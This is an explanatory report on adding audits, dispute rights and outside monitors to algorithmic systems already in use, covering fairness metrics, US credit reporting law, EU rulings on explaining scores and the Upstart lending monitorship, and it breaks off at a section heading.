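# Adding Oversight to Algorithmic Systems Already in Use: Lessons from Credit, Welfare and Recommender Systems for Frontier AI

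## What it means to add oversight to a system already in use

Retrofitted oversight means checks, duties or rights added to an algorithmic system after it has begun to affect people. A lender may already use the system to score loan applicants, or a welfare agency may use it to pick claimants for fraud investigations. A social media company may have run its recommender system (software that chooses which posts, videos or advertisements each user sees) for years. Then a regulator, a court or a newsroom gets involved, and people outside the organisation start to find out what the system does and sometimes force a change. This has happened in credit, welfare and social media, and their record matters more now that governments and businesses have built frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time) into their work before outside checks were in place.

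The main instrument is the audit, which Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define in *AI auditing* as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, done to hold someone to account. Independent here means separate from the engineers, so another team inside the same company can qualify. Monitoring is more intensive than an audit. A monitor is an outside party who has access to the system for a fixed period, tests it repeatedly and reports on it. The developer builds a model, and the deployer uses it on its own customers, claimants or staff. They are often different organisations, which complicates nearly everything discussed below.

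### Before launch and after

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, argued in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that outside audits usually came late. By the time academics or journalists tested a product, it had already harmed its users, and its faults had become hard or impossible to trace to a source. These testers could also see only the product's outputs. The paper proposed an internal audit during development, carried out by a dedicated team of employees. The team would have access that outsiders lack, including to the training data and intermediate models, and the company could still abandon the product because of what the team found.

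Oversight added to a system already in use comes too late to stop its launch, but checks before launch have limits too. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists what a test on historical data cannot anticipate: the population changes, users adapt to the system's outputs, and people use it in ways nobody planned. An auditor of a running system can measure what happened, but by then it has already affected real people, and any fix has to go in quickly, without time to retrain the whole model.

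Some laws require oversight both for new systems and for those already in use. New York City's Local Law 144, the running example in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), took effect in 2023. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. This requirement is a check before launch for new tools, but it was a retrofit for employers whose tools were already running in 2023.

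### The steps

Whoever adds the oversight has seven things to get done, roughly in this order:

1. Learn that the system exists. A refusal letter need not mention the software behind it. Looking at other industries, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, found that public inspections tend to start from a complaint or a rule of thumb about risk, which is little help against a system nobody knows to complain about.
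2. Get access to it, by consent, by law or by persistence.
3. Choose a standard to hold it to.
4. Measure it against that standard.
5. Change the system or stop it.
6. Repair past decisions. This takes a look-back review, in which somebody re-examines decisions the system has already made, reverses the wrong ones and pays people back.
7. Watch the system afterwards, because neither it nor the population it judges will hold still.

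The choice of standard limits what an audit can find. The US standards institute NIST tested commercial face recognition for years without comparing demographic groups. When it did compare them, in 2019, it found that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men, as Raji and colleagues recount. According to *Data Patching* (2026), an audit needs both a standard and an accountable actor, such as a vendor or a public agency, who can explain the problem or respond to it.

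Research on auditing covers measurement much more thoroughly than what comes after it. Birhane and colleagues describe stages running from discovering harms to publicising the results. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) notes that a similar list has no stage for updating the AI. Birhane and colleagues' findings are consistent with this omission. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, plus work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some audits led to the accountability their authors wanted. Recalls, redesigns and new rules were uncommon.

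### What the auditor gets to see

Public documents, such as contracts, annual reports, privacy notices and occasionally published code, give an outsider the least information. They can show that a system exists and what its owner claims about it, but not how it behaves. When X, formerly Twitter, published the structure of its recommender, readers learned that half of the posts a user sees come from accounts the user does not follow. But Cen and Alur point out that two models with the same structure can behave very differently once trained.

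With black-box access, an auditor can feed the system inputs and see its outputs, but not its code, data or internal workings. That is enough for a classic discrimination test, in which the auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compares the answers. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least this much access. The evidence comes from the model that makes the decisions, the auditor can try cases that have not come up yet, and the same test still works after the developer rebuilds the model.

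Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, are more critical of black-box access. A finite number of queries can prove that a system has a fault, but not that it has none, and the results depend on which queries the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the test can also correct the system's outputs on it without fixing the underlying flaw. This position is fairly close to that of Cen and Alur, who call black-box access a minimum and accept that it will often not be enough.

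A more basic problem with systems used to judge people is that querying the model shows whom it flags, but not whether they did anything wrong. To count wrongful flags, an auditor needs records of real decisions, including whom they concerned and how each case turned out. Even these records are incomplete. An agency that investigates only the people its system flags never learns how many of the others made errors, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The agency can estimate the errors it misses by investigating a random sample of cases, whatever their score.

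Full access covers the trained model, the source code and, ideally, the training data and design documents, so an auditor can investigate why the system behaves as it does. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An outsider testing feeds might have noticed the angry posts, but an auditor with the formula could have seen the fivefold weight. Casper and colleagues add that if an auditor can trace a fault to a component, the developer can fix that component, whereas a black-box finding mostly lets the developer retrain on the bad examples without knowing whether that will fix the fault.

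The more independent reviewers are of a company, the less access they tend to have to its system. In the typical arrangements that Vadlamani and colleagues tabulate, a company's own staff have full access, hired auditors have access to some of the internals, and outside researchers and civil society groups have black-box access.

### One table, two verdicts

Suppose a welfare agency runs a fraud model over 1,000 claimants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. The model flags some of them for investigation, and the agency pays the rest without investigating. Suppose also that the auditor knows whether each claim is fraudulent. All the numbers are invented.

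| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 200 | 100 |
| Claims without an error | 300 | 400 |
| Flagged, error | 150 | 75 |
| Flagged, no error | 50 | 25 |
| Not flagged, error | 50 | 25 |
| Not flagged, no error | 250 | 375 |
| Selection rate | 200/500 = 40% | 100/500 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 50/300 = 16.7% | 25/400 = 6.3% |
| Precision | 150/200 = 75% | 75/100 = 75% |
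| Approval rate | 300/500 = 60% | 400/500 = 80% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share it flags among people who did nothing wrong, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The adverse impact ratio divides one group's approval rate by the comparison group's. Here approval means payment without an investigation, so the ratio is 60/80, or 0.75. (Dividing the flag rates instead gives 2.0, which is why an auditor should always state which outcome went into the ratio.)

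Suppose the agency and a claimants' group each hire an auditor, and neither auditor makes a mistake. The agency's auditor checks precision and finds no problem, because three in four flags are correct in both groups. The claimants' auditor checks false positives and finds that honest people in group A are 2.7 times as likely to be investigated as honest people in group B.

Nor could better engineering easily satisfy them both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the quantities obey an identity:

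false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group's claims that contain an error, and the miss rate is the share of those errors that the model fails to flag. The identity follows from the definitions. A group has p × (1 − miss rate) correct flags per claim. Precision determines how many wrong flags there are for each correct one, and dividing the wrong flags per claim by 1 − p, the share of claims without errors, gives the false positive rate. In the table both groups have a precision of 75% and a miss rate of 25%, so the last two factors are identical. The first is 0.4/0.6 for group A and 0.2/0.8 for group B. This difference comes from the claims, not the model, and gives group A a higher false positive rate.

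Every way of avoiding this conflict has drawbacks. To lower group A's false positive rate to group B's while keeping precision at 75%, the model would have to catch only about 56 of group A's 200 errors, down from 150, while still catching three quarters of group B's. A model with equal false positive rates and equal miss rates would have a precision of 89% in group A and 75% in group B, so a flag would be more likely to be correct in group A. The conflict disappears only if the base rates match or the model never flags anyone wrongly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for probability scores, where the exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. Accepting approximate equality helps only when the data are close to one of those exceptions.

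In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the label was equally precise for both groups, meaning that the same share of those labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. Chouldechova found in the same Florida records that 51% of the black defendants had reoffended, against 39% of the white ones. Because those rates differ, any cutoff that makes the label equally precise for both groups must produce some imbalance in their error rates. A similar dispute has arisen in welfare. Sweden's social insurance agency questioned whether its supervisor's fairness tests were accepted ones, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*.

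Which measure should take priority depends on what a flag does to a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. By that reasoning, a fraud flag that freezes a family's income is closer to detention than to screening. Running every available measure would not certify the system as fair, since *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can do so. The base rates may also be misleading, because if the agency has always looked harder at group A, its files will show more errors there whether or not group A makes more.

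The law sometimes makes this choice. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of disparate impact, meaning that a rule neutral on its face falls harder on a protected group (people who share a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination). The invented agency's 0.75 would fail, although the legal test also considers whether there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the same need with a smaller disparity. Legal standards also change. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised that the federal guidelines on employee selection rest on an unconstitutional reading of the employment discrimination statute. By October the agency responsible had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw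 Disparate Impact Guidance*. A ratio that an auditor calculated under the rule in 2025 is still correct, but its legal significance is less certain.

### Why a running system is a different object

If the agency accepts the claimants' case and patches the model tonight, tomorrow's flags will be different, but the patch won't help the 75 honest people already flagged. Someone still has to find them, reopen their files and repay any money the investigations cost them, such as a month's rent. This is a separate project with its own budget and often its own legal authority.

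Oversight also needs records. *Auditable Agents* (2026), which is about AI agents that act in the world, argues that developers should design systems from the start so that their actions can be reconstructed. It also finds that partial accountability can survive when the usual logs fail. Oversight added later often has to rely on this partial accountability, because nobody designed the system to be audited.

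Stopping a system is also harder once it is in use. A developer that abandons a model before launch loses some money and pride. After launch, claimants depend on the model for their payments. The agency may have moved the staff who used to check claims by hand, written its procedures around the model's scores and signed a contract under which the vendor keeps the code. Each month of use makes the system harder to switch off and gives the deployer a better argument for leaving it on while the audit continues.

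Deployers also don't always control which model they are running. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models play a venture investor judging startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year after the first test, in September 2025, the providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn another from the access route the audit used. The remaining model had kept its name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but this preference had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The replacement models also favoured these founders, by varying amounts. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of such changes, while an audit under New York's hiring law remains valid for a year. Facchini proposes requiring a new audit when the model changes instead, and having providers attach a version record to every response.

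## Credit reports and scores: rights to see, dispute and be given reasons

American credit bureaus had kept files on borrowers for decades before Congress gave borrowers a right to know what was in them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 let the bureaus keep operating but gave them new duties, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 did much the same for lenders. Both laws rely heavily on borrowers to read their files, spot mistakes and ask for corrections.

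### How a file becomes a score

Three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, dominate the American market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, reported that in 2012 they held records on about 200 million people, which some 30,000 "furnishers", such as lenders and collection agencies, sent them voluntarily (*Report to Congress Under Section 319*, 2012). A bureau matches records to people by name, address, birth date and Social Security number. That number is often missing or mistyped, so the bureau will accept a record with the wrong number if the other details fit well enough. A person's file lists their loans and cards, payment record, bankruptcies, debts in collection and the companies that have asked to see the file.

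A lender that requests the file often gets a score with it. A statistical model, often one built by the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), produces the score by using the histories of past borrowers to predict how risky this one is. In the simplest kind of model, a scorecard, each factor earns a number of points and the total is the score. The model doesn't correct errors in the file, so a stranger's unpaid debt recorded there by mistake lowers the score as much as the borrower's own would.

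### Duties added in stages

The 1970 Act required bureaus to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, to tell people what their files contained and to investigate disputes. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must also send a notice. According to the FTC's Senate testimony, the notice tells the applicant how to get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. But the bureaus mostly pass on records from other companies, known as furnishers. Congress did not extend the duties to furnishers until 1996, and it added to their duties in 2003.

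The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lending discrimination based on sex and marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, religion, national origin and age, among other grounds, and entitled refused applicants to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal. A refused applicant can therefore learn these from the lender and ask the credit bureau what information the lender saw.

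### One disputed entry

Suppose a lender refuses a woman a car loan, and her free report shows a credit card she never opened, with two missed payments. She writes to the bureau, identifies the entry and encloses copies of any supporting documents. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if she sends more evidence during that time. It must pass all the relevant information to the bank that reported the card, which checks its records and replies. If the bank confirms the entry, the bureau usually keeps it. If the entry is wrong, or the bank cannot verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it. The bureau tells her the result, and if the entry stays, she can add a statement giving her side to the file.

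The bank's check is the weak point because if a fraudster opened the card in her name, the bank's records will show her name, and a clerk who compares them with the credit report will confirm the entry. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argued in 2009 that automated dispute handling leaves consumers unable to effectively challenge some errors.

Winning a dispute doesn't reverse a loan refusal. The consumer's score improves the next time a model calculates it, and if she asks, the bureau must send the correction to lenders that recently received her report. But the law doesn't require a look-back review, so those lenders have no duty to reconsider decisions they made with the uncorrected data.

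### How often the files are wrong

Congress ordered the FTC to measure the accuracy of credit reports. For the main study, researchers mailed invitations to a random sample chosen to match the national spread of credit scores. Only 3.9% took part, leaving 1,001 people with 2,968 reports. A study associate went through the reports with each participant and encouraged them to dispute any error that might affect their score. FICO then rescored the disputed reports.

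| Outcome | People | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed a possible error that could affect the score | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had a score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better price tier for car loans | 52 | 5.2% |

For over half of the 129 people, the largest score change was under 20 points, and only about one participant in 250 saw a change of more than 100, according to the FTC's summary. The price tier matters more than the number of points, since a single point can move a borrower into a different tier. If the 5.2% held for all 200 million people with credit files, about 10 million of them were at risk of paying too much for a car loan.

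The study counted an error as confirmed only if a bureau changed the report, so its measure of errors depended on the same dispute process that was supposed to correct them. Some deletions may have removed accurate entries that a furnisher failed to verify, and some rejected disputes may have been right. FICO calculated that 363 of the 572 disputed reports would have had a new score if participants had been right about everything they disputed, compared with the 211 that did. The study could not establish how many of the extra cases were real errors. It also provides little evidence about errors in a borrower's favour, which people rarely dispute. The low response rate could have skewed the sample towards people who already suspected a problem, although the FTC compared participants with people who did not respond and expected any bias to be modest.

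The industry took the findings as good news. Its statement, PR Newswire's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, cited a government estimate that only 1.3% to 3.9% of consumers file a dispute. That estimate looks less reassuring beside the FTC's finding that 26% of people found something to dispute when someone went through their reports with them, although the two figures are not strictly comparable.

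Disputing also left many people unsatisfied. Of the 262 who tried, 97 had every disputed item dealt with, 109 had only some items changed, and 56 got no change at all. In January 2015 the FTC reported on 121 participants with unresolved disputes. By then 37 accepted that the entry was correct, and 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up. Nobody checked these beliefs against the underlying accounts, but they show that people may still think an entry is wrong after their dispute is closed.

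### Complaints in 2025 and 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal regulator that now handles complaints about credit reporting. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.8 million of these complaints in 2025, up from a little over 150,000 in 2019. They made up 88% of all complaints the CFPB received in 2025, and many came from people who said they had already disputed an entry with a credit bureau. Companies closed 40% of the 2025 credit reporting complaints with non-monetary relief, typically a correction to the file, and 51% with an explanation only. Most of the rest got an administrative response, which a company can use when, for example, it suspects fraud.

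The 40% is not an error rate, and the CFPB said in June 2026 that companies had been using different definitions of relief. The companies' records of earlier disputes are also inconsistent. About 90% of the people complaining of errors said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the bureau, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian reported earlier attempts at least as often as consumers did. By the end of that period, all three bureaus were taking more than 50 days on average to answer, and some of their replies had each gone, nearly word for word, to more than 1,000 people.

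The CFPB blames the surge in complaints on credit repair companies, social media influencers, AI tools that complain on people's behalf and businesses that dispute accurate entries to raise scores. The National Consumer Law Center replies that the complaints reflect real problems, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. Both could be true, but the outcome data are too inconsistent to show how much of the surge each explains. The CFPB has also made complaining harder. Since February 2026 it has warned people on its website not to complain about a credit report until they have filed a dispute with the credit bureau, and has required them to make statements about their eligibility that the National Consumer Law Center (2026) calls legally dubious.

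### Getting reasons out of a score

A scorecard makes reasons fairly easy to derive, because each factor has its own points. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one method. A lender can compare the refused applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Here is an invented case with a pass mark of 200:

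| Factor | Applicant | Just passed (average) | Shortfall | All applicants (average) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Share of credit limit used | 30 | 60 | 30 | 62 | 32 |
| Length of history | 25 | 30 | 5 | 60 | 35 |
| Recent applications | 45 | 42 | none | 48 | 3 |
| Total | 160 | 202 | | 250 | |

If the applicant is compared with people who narrowly passed, her main problem is that she uses too much of her credit limit. If she is compared with all applicants, it is her short credit history. Both reasons are accurate, but she can pay down a card this month, while her history will lengthen only with time.

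Many machine learning models don't give each factor its own points to compare. Suppose a model takes 40 points off applicants who have both a short history and a nearly exhausted credit limit, but nothing off those with only one of these problems. An applicant with both would get all 40 points back by fixing either one. A factor-by-factor comparison would therefore attribute 40 points to each problem, or 80 in total, when she lost only 40. The Shapley value, a popular alternative from game theory, averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. It attributes 20 points to each problem, so the total is right, but neither figure shows that fixing one problem would recover all 40.

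Real models can have hundreds of inputs, many of which overlap. If ten of them measure card debt in slightly different ways, the explanation method may divide the debt's effect among all ten, leaving none large enough to make the list of main reasons. Lenders can group related inputs, or choose a model that keeps its factors separate. But a lender that uses a complicated model has to make choices about how to explain its decisions, and the applicant never sees those choices.

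### Who owes the explanation in the EU

European courts have had to consider who must explain a decision when one company builds a score and another uses it. A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the decisions. EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. On SCHUFA's reading, she could not get that information from anyone, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender did not know how the score worked.

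The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, the person consents or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it.

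In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. In the 40-point example, the Shapley values don't give the applicant that information.

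The court also ruled out blanket claims of trade secrecy. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. This matters because a company's explanation can be clear but false. An expert in the Austrian case had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that the customer could check the company's explanation against them. These rights are slow to enforce. The customer won a final ruling in Austria in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to get it carried out.

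### US rules in late 2026

American applicants are still entitled to reasons, but the CFPB has withdrawn much of its advice on what lenders owe them. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists one from 2022, which said that a lender using a complex algorithm must still give specific reasons. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists two others. One warned lenders against ticking stock reasons on a sample form when these were not the real ones, and the other set out what counts as a reasonable investigation of a dispute. The withdrawal notice did not question the content of any of the documents, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, and withdrawing guidance does not change the statute.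 But a lender with a hard-to-explain model now has less official pressure to explain it well. Enforcement has also weakened. Goodwin's *Credit Reporting*, a law firm's review of the year, counts six credit reporting matters that the CFPB dropped in 2025.

The change to discrimination law goes further: a CFPB rule published in April 2026 and in effect since July 21 removes disparate impact from Regulation B. Reversing its earlier position, the agency now holds that the 1974 Act does not cover neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026)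 noted that it was unclear, when the rule came out, whether courts would accept the agency's reading of the Act.

### What one person can correct

Individual rights work best on errors that people can recognise, such as a stranger's debt on their credit report. They are best placed to notice such errors, and in the FTC's study four in five people who disputed something got a change to their report. But people have to check their reports and persist if their first dispute is rejected.

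An applicant whose file is correct has nothing to dispute, even if the model weighs it badly. She also cannot detect a disparity between groups. "Short credit history" may be an accurate reason for every person who receives it, while the factor excludes one group far more than another and adds little to the prediction. Discovering this requires the results for thousands of applicants and a way to try other models. An outside monitor had both when it tested the online lender Upstart between 2020 and 2024. The 2026 rule therefore weakens the part of US credit law that dealt with whole models, and leaves applicants more reliant on individual rights, which cannot address problems in a model as a whole.

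Complaints could in principle make up some of the difference, since a regulator that receives millions of them might notice repeated errors from one furnisher or in one kind of entry. For now, the CFPB says it cannot treat its complaint data as a reliable picture of the market. AI tools make this harder because they make both justified and unjustified complaints easier to file, and a larger number of complaints will not make the data reliable. The FTC's 1,001 volunteers were an imperfect sample, but the agency knew how many people it had invited and how many reports they had checked, so it could estimate how common errors were.

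## Upstart's lending model under an outside monitor, 2020 to 2024

Upstart is an American online platform that uses a machine learning model to approve and price loans. Its partner banks made 1.3 million loans through the platform in 2021. From December 2020 to March 2024, an outside monitor could investigate how the model treated different groups of applicants and whether another model would have treated them more equally. Upstart agreed to the monitor and paid for it after two advocacy groups and several senators objected to the company's use of education data.

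### How the monitor came in

Upstart launched its platform in 2014 to reach people with short credit histories, so its model also considered where they had studied and what degree they had. In 2017 the CFPB gave the company a no-action letter, saying it did not currently intend to take fair lending action over the model. In return, Upstart ran its own fair lending tests and sent the agency the results.

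In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published *Educational Redlining*, an outside test of Upstart's pricing. The group requested quotes on Upstart's website for a $30,000 loan to a 24-year-old New Yorker, changing the college and keeping details such as income and savings the same. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that the group had collected its 26 quotes over two and a half months. In that time both the model and the tester's credit report had changed, which Upstart said explained about half of the price differences. The group disagreed. Both accounts appear in Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of four public reports by the law firm that became the monitor.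 The dispute was hard to settle without Upstart's own data, because an outsider cannot keep the model from changing between quotes.

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, joined the talks, and Upstart changed its model before any monitoring began. The model had grouped colleges by their students' average admissions test scores, and Upstart switched to grouping them by their graduates' earnings. It also adjusted the earnings figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority racial group, so that the average for these colleges equals the average for the rest. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10% more than the average for such colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above average overall. The monitor tested only the changed model, so its reports do not show whether these changes reduced any disparity.

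### What the contract allowed

The three parties signed the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) that December. Upstart would pay a fee of up to $1.75 million, which could not depend on the findings. All three could comment on drafts, but the monitor had the final say. Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. If it refused, the two groups could not ask a court to enforce that promise, but they could end the agreement and sue over the model, which they had promised not to do while the agreement ran.

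The monitor was to look for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", but the parties did not define "maintain". They also set no numerical target for reducing disparities, whereas a later settlement set one for Meta's housing ads.

The monitor had more than black-box access but less than full access. It received data on individual loans, a list of the model's inputs and the software that sets prices, but Upstart had to hand over source code only if the tests required it. The monitor's consultants searched for alternatives using a copy of the model that they had built, and planned to check promising results in Upstart's own systems. For one test, they worked with generic labels instead of the inputs' real names. The monitor later said that these safeguards made the work much slower than a company's internal testing or a regulator's confidential review. The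 contract also kept Upstart's specific test results out of the public reports, so readers know only that the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90.

### The disparity

Upstart's model predicts how likely an applicant is to default or to repay early. Pricing software turns these predictions into an interest rate. If the rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum, Upstart declines the application. A slightly higher risk estimate can therefore lead Upstart to refuse someone it would otherwise have offered an expensive loan.

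The monitor followed the three-step test for disparate impact that applied to all lending at the time (the CFPB removed it from its lending rules in 2026):

1. Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, would a less discriminatory alternative also serve that need?

The first step requires knowing applicants' race, which lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't record. Upstart estimated it from surnames and addresses. Someone with an even chance of being Black or white counted as half a person in each group. The monitor then calculated the adverse impact ratio for approvals and treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to matter. Relman Colfax's second report (2021) explains why this threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule in employment. A lender can rebuild an automated model and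 measure the effect fairly precisely, while an employer would find it much harder to predict the effect of a different hiring test.

The threshold also keeps a trivial loss for one group from blocking a large improvement for another. In the monitor's hypothetical example, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without a threshold, that drop could rule the alternative out.

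The monitor did not adjust the ratio for creditworthiness. Doing so would have assumed that the model already used credit history in the least discriminatory way possible, which the monitor was supposed to test in the third step.

In early 2021, only Black applicants had an approval-rate ratio below the 0.90 threshold. Women were also approved less often than men, but their ratio was above it. Data through early 2022 gave the same result. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were below the monitor's pricing threshold. The parties' closing announcement, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), was therefore slightly too favorable in reporting that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities".

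A ratio below 0.90 does not prove that a lender broke the law, and the monitor had often seen such ratios in other credit models. For the second step, the monitor assumed that predicting default and early repayment was a legitimate need, so the remaining step was to search for an alternative.

### Looking for proxies

The monitor also investigated whether any input was a close proxy, meaning that it helped the model mainly because it stood in for a protected characteristic. The law treats using a close proxy for race much like using race itself, so this question was separate from disparate impact.

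The monitor trained simple models to guess a borrower's race, sex or age group from Upstart's inputs, and compared their guesses with random ones based only on how common each group was. The scores below combine precision with the share of the group that the model correctly identifies, and a perfect score is 1.

| Guessing a borrower's | Random guess | Best model using Upstart's inputs |
|---|---|---|
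| Race or national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Age (62 or over) | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The monitor considered the gains for race and sex too small to matter, and no single input strongly predicted either. Some inputs, such as graduation year, did reveal age. The monitor retrained Upstart's model on younger borrowers alone and then on older borrowers alone, with and without these inputs. An input that helps only by separating old from young should not improve accuracy within either group. Removing the inputs made at least one of the models slightly but measurably less accurate, so they were not purely proxies for age. Upstart already capped some time-related inputs, so that all values above a certain point counted the same. It made this practice a formal policy and, on the monitor's advice, tightened the cap for inputs such as graduation year.

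The monitor acknowledged that this method could miss proxies that a machine learning model creates internally by combining inputs. A combination can reveal a borrower's group even when no single input does. Suppose half of group A have both a car loan and a store card and the other half have neither, while half of group B have only the loan and the other half have only the card. Each product is equally common in both groups, so neither indicates a borrower's group by itself, but together they identify it perfectly. The monitor could not see whether Upstart's model had built such combinations, so it said it could not rule out proxies. It suggested that Upstart weigh this risk when deciding whether to use a more interpretable model.

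### Looking for an alternative

To find a less discriminatory model, the monitor's consultants tried many combinations of Upstart's existing inputs. They retrained the model on each combination, adjusted its settings and recorded its accuracy and disparities. They could also keep every input and change only the settings.

The monitor would recommend an alternative only if it met several constraints:

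- Its accuracy was not meaningfully worse than that of the current model.
- It passed the ordinary checks that a lender would run on any new model.
- It did not push another group's approval ratio below 0.90, or worsen one that was already below.
- It did not become meaningfully less accurate for another protected group.

As is usual in lending, the training data contained nothing about rejected applicants, so neither the current model nor any alternative could learn from reliable applicants whom earlier versions had turned away.

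Relman Colfax's third report (2022) focuses on two candidates, Model 2 and Model 4. Its measure of accuracy is a confidential error score that reflects both default and early repayment, with lower scores meaning greater accuracy.

| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | better | better still, at least 0.90 |
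| Applicants accepting a loan | up 3.7% | up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | down 3.6% | down 12.2% |

The profit estimates assume the current model predicts every borrower's risk correctly, which the monitor knew to be false. In the monitor's tests, the model predicted more defaults than occurred, so some of the extra borrowers were probably safer than these estimates imply. Model 2 was as good as the current model at identifying people who would default, which suggests it lost accuracy mostly in predicting early repayment. Model 4 missed more defaulters but turned away fewer people who would have repaid. The monitor concluded that Model 2 was probably a viable alternative and that Model 4 had lost too much accuracy to recommend.

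### The model changes first

Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished the analysis. Model 2 was therefore a variant of a model Upstart no longer used, and the monitor never finished checking that it was equally accurate for other groups. Instead of recommending Model 2, the monitor recommended that Upstart run the same kind of search on the new model and at every later update. This was a sensible way to deal with a changing model, but it left the search to Upstart.

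The CFPB had a similar problem in 2022. Upstart's second no-action letter, issued in 2020, required the company to notify the agency before making significant changes to its model. In April 2022, Upstart told the agency it wanted to add many new variables, and the agency asked for more time to review them. Upstart then asked to end the arrangement early so it could respond promptly to market changes, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). The CFPB terminated the letter that June. Upstart lost its special protection from enforcement but no longer had to wait for the agency to review its changes.

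### When is an alternative accurate enough?

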